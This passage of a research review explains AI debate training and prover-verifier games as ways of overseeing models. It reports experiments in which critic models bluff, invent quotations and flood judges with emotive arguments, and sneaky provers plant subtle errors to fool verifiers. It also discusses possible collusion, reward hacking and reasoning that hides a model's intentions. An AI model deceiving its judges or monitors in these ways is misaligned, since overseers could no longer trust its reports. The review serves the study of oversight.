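A win rate can stay stable while both players are still improving at the same pace or cycling through the same strategies. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran *cross-play* checks, in which a player from one point in training faces opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later. If later proposers beat the same critic more often, the proposer is still learning. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. The proposer's accuracy levelled off at about the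 same point.

### What the critic learned

Some critiques were very useful. In one debate, the proposer was minimizing an expression and assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower limit. The critic pointed out that at this limit the underlying cubic equation has only one real solution, while the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

The critic also learned to nitpick, for example by asking whether the numbers in a problem had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end it almost never did. Most runs used a prompt to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. A prompt to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward evidently mattered more than the instructions.

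Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, and compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Only the proposer's first answer will be used, and the researchers want it to survive the strongest possible attack. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

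This advantage ruined the game in preliminary runs that had no limit on the critique's length. The critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. These runs all trained similarly. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held.

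Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it shortens honest explanations as well as bluster, and an error that takes 300 words to explain may go unpunished.

The judge also limits what a critic can learn. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when trained on the answer key, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or may have changed too rarely, to teach the critic much.

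Other ways of helping the judge did worse. Showing it two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking than in the baseline. When the proposer had to write short, numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and later fell quickly.

### A handicapped judge and disobedient players

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself, so Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker version, with step-by-step reasoning turned off and responses limited to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge even faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped further, making it almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. The reply brought no benefit with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

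The debates were less encouraging than the results. With the weaker judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's replies used capital letters and accusations. In one debate, a reply worked as intended. The critic vaguely told the judge to look hard at some calculus, the proposer explained why the calculus was standard, and the judge accepted the correct solution. The better results suggest that such replies help overall, but they don't show that the players learned to argue honestly.

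The researchers also tested bad starting instructions by telling the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. At first it did, and sometimes it even wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the prompt, both with and without a critic, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. After that, debate again protected the judge better than the baseline did.

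This is probably because solving the problem is an easier way to win than defending a planted error. By contrast, when the researchers told a critic to lead the weak judge to the wrong verdict, it kept inventing errors until the end of training because the judge kept believing it. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model can easily ignore a prompt that conflicts with its reward, whereas a model that acquired a bad goal in earlier training might hide that goal. Two such models might cooperate to fool the judge. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives accurate rewards only if both sides are trying to win, and that they rely on starting with models that are not already misaligned enough to collude.

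### A better proposer and a worse judge

A concurrent experiment with smaller models produced a stranger combination of results. Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and they debated problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It decided after a single critique in the shorter version of the game, and in the longer version after the proposer had replied and the critic had responded once more.

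The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training in both versions. With the weak judge, it ended higher than in a baseline without a critic but lower than in a run that used the answer key. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already identify nearly all the correct solutions.

In the longer game, however, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to make *spurious critiques*, which condemned every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then call the solution incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

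Although most correct solutions lost, they presumably earned more on average than wrong ones, so the proposer could still improve. If the critic keeps getting better at deception, the judge will eventually reject every solution. All solutions will then earn the same reward, and the proposer will have nothing to learn from.

The published curves come from a single random seed, so they provide little evidence of how reliably one method beats another. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. They limited each piece of writing, including private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this limit was meant to weaken a policy that could already solve most of the problems. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to apply its existing skills within the limit, rather than getting better at mathematics.

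The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the easiest way for the critic to earn reward was to overwhelm the judge. Kenton and colleagues blocked the most obvious way of doing this and used a stronger judge, which was not overwhelmed. The concurrent experiment shows what can happen when the critic has more freedom and speaks last.

### Selecting answers in place of training

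Training runs are expensive, and their results depend on many settings. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximates debate training with a nested form of best-of-N sampling. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. The judge reads each solution together with one critique and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

The researchers can then calculate what a more strongly optimized player would choose without generating anything new. If the judge's scores put a solution in position r out of N, counting up from the worst, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

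$$\pi_n(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Reversing the ranking in the same formula gives the selection probabilities for a critic that selects for low scores. Each solution's value is its average score under that critic, and the proposer selects among solutions by those values.

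For example, suppose the judge gives a faulty program a score of 0.9 and a sound one 0.8 when it reads them without critiques. Best-of-N selection would pick the faulty program. If critiques lower the faulty program's score to 0.4 and the sound one's to 0.7, selection would pick the sound program instead.

Arcadia Alignment applied the method to 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in Lean). The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy, so judge hacking occurred without any training. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

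Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and puzzles but made the Lean results worse. A proposer that used as many tokens for thinking as a whole debate did worse than the debate on programming and puzzles, so the gains there did not come only from more computation. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than the debate.

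Optimizing the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques led to about the same accuracy as using an ordinary one. The researchers don't treat this as proof that critic training is useless, because stronger selection leaves fewer critiques contributing to each estimate, which makes the results noisier where a benefit might appear.

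Results also varied between problems, which the average does not show. On half of the ten programming problems, the optimized critic helped, usually because its best critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem it did harm, because even its best critiques did not include such an input.

One of the successful critiques shows how loosely a judge may check such a claim. The program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a network made up of a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. After a weaker critique that gave the same figure, the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. After a stronger critique that gave the right value as 4, the judge put it at zero. The right value is 5, because the walk takes one step out, one step back and an average of three more. The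 formula does fail, so the verdict was right, but the critique's value was also wrong, and the same mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

### Does the critic need to learn?

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that debate may need only a well-prompted critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic and proposer must train together, because in their preliminary runs, keeping the critic fixed while the proposer trained gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. They mention these runs in one sentence and give no figures, so the conflict may be small. Several differences between the experiments could explain it.

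The most plausible explanation is the amount of time the proposer has to exploit a fixed opponent. Best-of-N can only choose among 50 solutions the model has already written. Training can gradually produce solutions that the original model would almost never write, including ones tailored to get past a particular critic. Given enough training steps, a policy may learn to fool both a fixed critic and a fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a trained critic might start to matter only at that stage.

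Best-of-N also chooses separately for each question, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them, such as using phrases like "the judge is convinced." Such tricks seem to matter in training. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones widened far more for RLVR than for the AI judge. They infer that persuading the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill, because the judge makes the same mistakes across problems.

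The two fixed critics also differed in how many critiques they supplied. Arcadia Alignment averaged its ordinary critic over as many as 50 critiques per solution, whereas Kenton and colleagues' standard procedure uses one. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, a researcher tested the two effects separately and found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest ones added almost nothing, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. A fixed critic might therefore work better in training if every solution received several critiques, though this would take more compute.

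Alternatively, the fixed critic in the mathematics experiment may have had too small an advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checks its claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably had a large advantage over a judge that answered in one word. Kenton and colleagues don't say how much better their fixed critic was than their judge, which could reason at length and solve two thirds of the problems by itself. But the one-word format probably isn't the whole explanation, because Arcadia Alignment's conclusions about critics did not change when it let its judge reason and vote eight times on the programming problems.

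Finally, Arcadia Alignment may have underestimated what a trained critic could do. To save money, its debaters wrote without reasoning first. A critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it. Choosing the best of ten such critiques is a poor substitute for training a critic that reasons before writing.

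A direct test would be to train one proposer against a strong, fixed critic and another against a critic that learns. Both runs would use the same number of critiques per solution and continue well past the point where the run with the fixed critic starts to fail. Until someone does this, it is safer to assume that a fixed critic can improve a judge's choice among existing answers but may not protect the judge through a long training run.

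### Training without an answer key

The researchers could measure this only because every task had a checkable answer. In most of the work debate is meant for, such as open-ended research, the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy would both be unknown. Developers might still notice a critic that wins every debate, but it would be much harder to spot a judge slowly becoming less reliable while the win rate stayed level.

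The debates might also be worse. The judge can check a false claim about a cubic equation by calculation, but it may have no way to check a misleading claim about whether an experiment is worth running. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to distinguish from sound ones on such tasks.

Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller policy with a smaller judge and measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training, instead of the answer key. This would expose tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but if the same argument misled both judges, the measurements would show an improvement that had not happened.

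## How a prover-verifier game is trained, and how robust its verifier becomes

In debate training the judge stays the same, so the players have the whole run to find its weaknesses. A prover-verifier game trains the verifier along with the prover. When a prover finds a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, that solution becomes training data for the next verifier.

### Why the verifier should commit first

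Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, using yes-or-no questions. The prover reads a question x and sends a message z, and the verifier then states a probability p that the answer is yes. The verifier wants to be right, while the prover always wants a yes. If y is the correct answer, their losses are

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x, z)] \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)]$$

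The prover and verifier cooperate when the correct answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no, so the verifier should learn to trust only the messages it can check.

The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, and half of the correct answers are yes. If its messages reveal the answer, the verifier will give "yes" a probability near zero in half of all cases, and the logarithm makes the prover's loss in those cases enormous. If its messages carry no information, the verifier's best strategy is to give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is only about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

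Whether the players choose their strategies before or after seeing the question also matters. In the formal model, a verifier that chooses afterwards can pick "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, without learning to check anything. If both players choose at the same time and see the question afterwards, a good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send informative ones. Neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

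These problems disappear if the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question. The prover can then respond to that strategy, so any weakness in it lowers the verifier's payoff. Anil and colleagues prove that if a complete and sound verifier exists, every equilibrium of this version of the game is a complete and sound protocol.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the guarantee fails if even the best available verifier sometimes accepts a false claim. Its counterexample has four possible inputs, one of which has the answer yes and can be much more common than the others. When it is, the verifier gets the lowest average loss by nearly always outputting yes, even though this lets the prover get false claims accepted on the rarer inputs whose answer is no. A more reliable protocol exists, but it isn't an equilibrium.

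### Finding a coloured plus

Calculating how a prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two players in turn in their experiments. After training, they tested the verifier's robustness by freezing it and either continuing to train the prover against it or directly adjusting the messages to raise the verifier's score.

They needed this test because high accuracy during training can be misleading. A prover may have a "tell", a quirk in its messages that differs between true and false claims. The verifier can use the tell without checking the claim, but a better prover would learn to hide it.

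In one task, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing a single plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, if the plus was blue, the prover sent its location. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

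The frozen verifier still accepted all the true claims. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover, and about 99% of them when the researchers optimized the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. These figures come from the best point in the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so the experiment shows that training can produce a robust verifier but not that it does so reliably.

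Anil and colleagues proved more about an even simpler task, in which the prover can send a valid proof or a blank message but can't forge a proof. If the players learn simultaneously and the verifier learns faster, gradient descent reaches the right protocol. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only blank messages.

### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in the game on grade-school mathematics problems. The models came from the GPT-4 family and are far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of how the game behaves than of how well a verifier would perform today.

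Here the verifier doesn't answer the question itself. It reads a problem x and a proposed solution z and gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1 for whether the final answer is correct. Let c(x, z) be 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. A prover π and a verifier v are complete if, for every problem,

$$c(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

and sound if, for every problem and every prover π′ in the same family of models 𝓗 as π,

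$$c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

The verifier therefore only has to resist opponents of the same kind as the model it is meant to check. Completeness, however, is stricter than usual because the prover must solve every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, consider this unnatural, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs of its correct answers.

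The game has a helpful prover h and a sneaky prover s. The verifier's utility is

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\big]$$

where the loss ℓ is zero only if the score matches the solution's correctness. The provers' combined utility is

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x)))\big]$$

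The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role, meaning that the helpful prover's solution is correct or the sneaky prover's is incorrect. The reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score.

Kirchner and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a verifier v and helpful prover h are complete and sound exactly when they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. If they are complete and sound, the helpful prover earns the highest possible reward, the sneaky prover can't get credit for a wrong solution, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so none of them can gain by changing strategy.

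Now suppose the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier could have committed to judging every solution correctly, so its loss must be zero, and it must give the full score to every correct solution from the helpful prover. If the helpful prover gave a wrong solution to some problem, it would gain by switching to a correct one. If any wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. Neither can happen at an equilibrium, so both properties hold.

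The proof assumes that the provers can use any rule for turning problems into solutions. A language model can represent only some of these rules, and its outputs are partly random. A real sneaky prover may therefore never find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept, in which case the verifier will look sound until a better attacker finds one. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available, which is a strong assumption for a model with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not find it.

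### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues enlarged a standard set of grade-school problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and divided the problems at random between the verifier and the prover, so that the two never trained on the same problem. A round then goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
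2. They train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. They train a single prover model by reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. A prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, the researchers tell it to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
4. They stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next verifier.

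For a correct solution z⁺ and an incorrect solution z⁻ to the same problem, the verifier in step 2 learns to increase

$$\log \sigma\big(V(x, z^+) - V(x, z^-)\big)$$

V is a score that can be any number, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first solution is the correct one. A small penalty keeps the scores centred near zero.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, and only the verifier's training data changes. Because that data includes wrong solutions from earlier rounds, a trick the prover has already used should stop fooling the verifier. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for a general audience, explains that this forces the prover to look for a new strategy every round.

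### A reward that puts persuasion first

The reward that worked best is called *signed relative convincingness*. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score gives a centred score V′, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

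Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1. The average is 3, so the centred scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The table shows what each solution would earn in either role.

| Solution | Centred score | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Wrong | −2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

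In the helpful role, the prover learns to write more solutions like B and fewer like A. But C earns no more than D, even though C is correct. A wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5 would lose only 0.5, so it would do better than C. This breaks the theorem's condition that a solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues broke the condition deliberately, so that the reward would depend more on convincing the verifier than on fitting the role, and found that training converged better.

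They also tried a reward that does meet the conditions (apart from a difference in the range of scores), called *correctness-gated convincingness*. A prover receives the verifier's score if its solution fits its role, and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slow to learn to be convincing. Later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool them fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

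Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles soon adopted different writing styles. If helpful solutions are nearly always correct and sneaky ones nearly always wrong, the verifier can learn to recognize the style instead of the errors. To check, they trained a very small model to identify which role had written a solution. With signed relative convincingness, the model could do this almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the first reward and reused it for the second.

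The third reward was the verifier's score, with no roles. This amounts to ordinary RLHF in which developers retrain the reward model after each failure. The researchers let the prover run until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its correct and incorrect solutions to the verifier's data. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, but the verifiers only sometimes became more resistant to sneaky provers trained with the other two rewards. One likely reason is that this version does not reward any player specifically for being wrong, so the verifier is trained only on errors that happen to raise the score. A small pilot study found no clear benefit for human readers.

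### How hard the later verifiers are to fool

With signed relative convincingness, the sneaky role needed more steps in each round before over 90% of its answers were wrong. The verifier might have been improving, but the helpful and sneaky roles might also have been interfering with each other, since they shared one set of weights.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. These attackers targeted verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training, using each of the three rewards. With either of the role-based rewards, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the score-only reward, it counted as successful when accuracy fell below 20%.

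Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The improvement also held against attackers with rewards that the verifier had not faced in training, so the verifier had learned more than how to recognize one opponent. However, the test only measures how long an attack takes, and an attacker that trained for more than 8,000 steps could still succeed.

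Kim and Lee saw a similar pattern with much smaller open models, in a version of the game where the prover rewrites another model's solution. In its sneaky role, the prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran only two rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifier with best-of-N sampling. A helpful prover that solves more problems will make any verifier's selections look better, so they gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and checked whether its top choice was correct. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The success rate rose over the rounds, even when the set included many incorrect solutions. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round, so some of the gain may have come from solutions that were easier to check.

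The sneaky prover's mistakes also changed. Near the end of the initial round, it answered a problem about three exams by adding 45 and 90 to get 110, converting three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracting 110 from 150 to get 33. In a solution from round 3, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has them buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

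GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the wrong solutions fit this pattern. The average passage became more valid over the rounds, while the worst passage in each solution remained clearly flawed. The trend was uneven, though, and another solution from round 3 contained the claim that November has 11 days.

### How large the verifier should be

The game behaved similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, but training became unstable when the verifier had only one ten-thousandth. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, wrote a long passage about "useful concepts" and "useful notations" and gave its answer in dollars. The verifier may have been too weak to distinguish a solution from nonsense.

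A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They can't rule out that poor settings caused either failure, because they had tuned the mixture of training data only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

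Equal players can produce a useful verifier in a related game. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a process reward model, which is a verifier that judges individual steps of a solution. A second model tried to insert an error into a correct step from a reference solution. It earned 1 if the wrong step fooled the verifier, 0 if the verifier caught the error, and −1 if the step was still correct. Both players started as Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers switched between training one and training the other every five updates. Half of the verifier's training steps were correct, and the other half were errors from current and past versions of its opponent, so that it would keep catching older kinds of errors.

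Juneja and colleagues then used the verifier to guide four other models through mathematics problems. In an unweighted average of the reported scores on five benchmarks, this verifier was about 2 percentage points ahead of the best verifier trained without an opponent. Replacing one or both players with a 13-billion-parameter model improved the results further, and enlarging the opponent helped more than enlarging the verifier. However, the larger model came from an older generation, Llama 2, so size was not the only difference.

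These results are consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' failure with equal players, because the two experiments measured different things. A verifier can help a cooperative model choose its next step and still be fooled by an attacker that trains against it. The corrupting model's task was also easier than a sneaky prover's, since it only had to corrupt one step of a solution it hadn't written.

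### Answer keys and untested attacks

The game needs known answers, so Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where answers are too difficult or expensive to collect. They used a single dataset, so they couldn't test whether the game's benefits carry over to other subjects. Juneja and colleagues need more than the answers, because they compare a corrupted step with a reference solution to decide whether the step is wrong.

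Checking solutions against an answer key also misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Kirchner and colleagues' training counts such a solution as correct, which teaches the verifier to accept it. This would be a serious weakness in tasks such as mathematical proof, where the reasoning is what needs checking.

A verifier learns only from the errors its opponent produces. Juneja and colleagues found that their verifier often failed to notice when a theorem was applied where it doesn't hold. For example, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose terms didn't alternate. They suspect that the corrupting model was too small to produce errors of this kind.

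Kirchner and colleagues' attackers saw only the verifier's scores. The researchers didn't try attacks that use a verifier's internal workings to search for strings that raise its score, or the methods used to get around chatbots' safety training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models that had not trained against an opponent. Optimized strings easily fooled the smallest of three such models, had only a small effect on a second and failed against the third. Models trained to score highly with verifiers of this kind got near-perfect scores but solved almost none of the problems correctly. Nobody has shown how much a prover-verifier game would protect against the same attacks.

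Newer verifiers at least start out harder to fool. In an experiment from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to difficult science questions and tried to convince the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no special training as a verifier, of wrong ones. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. It did so in 18 of 198 when the researchers also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to maintain a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet was only following a prompt, however, and a prover trained on Haiku's verdicts could learn from the few arguments that worked and use them much more often.

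## Legibility: how it is measured and what it costs in accuracy

A prover-verifier game produces solutions that a small trained verifier can check. Researchers hope people will also find these solutions easier to check, but "legible" can mean several things, and the games directly train only legibility to the verifier.

### Checkable, readable and faithful

Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime. One reply is "No, because 83 × 97 = 8,051." Anyone with a calculator can check this, although it doesn't show how the model found the factors. Another reply is that most numbers of this size aren't prime, so 8,051 probably isn't either. This is easy to read but gives no proof to check. A third reply is that 8,051 was on a list of non-primes in the model's training data. That could be a *faithful* account of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't help anyone verify the answer.

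Kirchner and colleagues use "legible" to mean that people can check the solutions, accepting correct ones and rejecting wrong ones that look similar. It doesn't matter how the prover reasoned. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that other researchers call a text legible if a person can read and follow it, and sometimes ask an AI judge to decide.

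Prover-verifier games train models to write solutions that are easy to check. These solutions may also become more readable if the same things confuse small verifiers and people. The prover's reward depends on its final answer and the verifier's score, so a convincing solution gets the same reward whether or not it is faithful to how the model found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on a model's reasoning could make the model more likely to hide its intentions.

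Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give two examples in which evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In the first, a model looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers found a pattern in its internal activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that the written step reflects something the model used.

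But a jury of three OpenAI models could not grade the analyses reliably, even with the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. It gave the right grade (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the model claimed that a null character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it.

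In the second example, a monitor correctly identified which answers a model had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the written reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

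Checkability is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a proof is valid. Faithfulness matters more when someone needs to know a model's motives, such as whether it recommended a weak experiment by mistake or to sabotage the research.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors. For each grade-school problem, a contractor had 45 seconds to decide whether a proposed solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and were never told whether their judgements were right. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

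One set of solutions came from a prover trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's, making nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones that most need checking.

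Part of the decline may be due to length, since a long solution is hard to read in 45 seconds. More time would probably help with the longer solutions but not with the unintelligible ones.

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of the game. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were about as easy to judge. The game therefore preserved legibility that training for correctness alone would have destroyed, but it didn't improve on the starting model's legibility, which was already fairly high because that model had trained on derivations written by people.

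The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors had one minute per solution, and their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, though it stayed fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy in later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could.

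If the decline is real, it supports using a small verifier as a stand-in for people, since errors that were harder for the verifier to catch were also harder for the contractors. It would also mean that a sneaky prover could mislead human readers, who, unlike the verifier, aren't trained on its latest tricks. The main study couldn't test this danger because its wrong solutions came from provers trained to give correct solutions.

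### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did, which would mean the starting model solved about 40%.

The legibility tax may have arisen partly because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so it couldn't try a messy approach without making the solution harder to check. Its accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky roles shared the same weights.

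The size of the legibility tax also depends on when the other prover stops training. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped it earlier, when it was less accurate and more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose that point. They think they may have overestimated the tax. They also suggest having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a readable proof.

### A solver and a translator

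Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026 with what they call a *decoupled* prover-verifier game:

1. The researchers train a solver to give correct answers, then freeze it.
2. A translator rewrites the solver's working as a clear proof that must end in the same answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is free to use any argument, but it must reach a wrong answer. It sees the correct answer so that it knows what to avoid.
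3. A smaller verifier and the translator then train in alternating rounds, as in the ordinary game.

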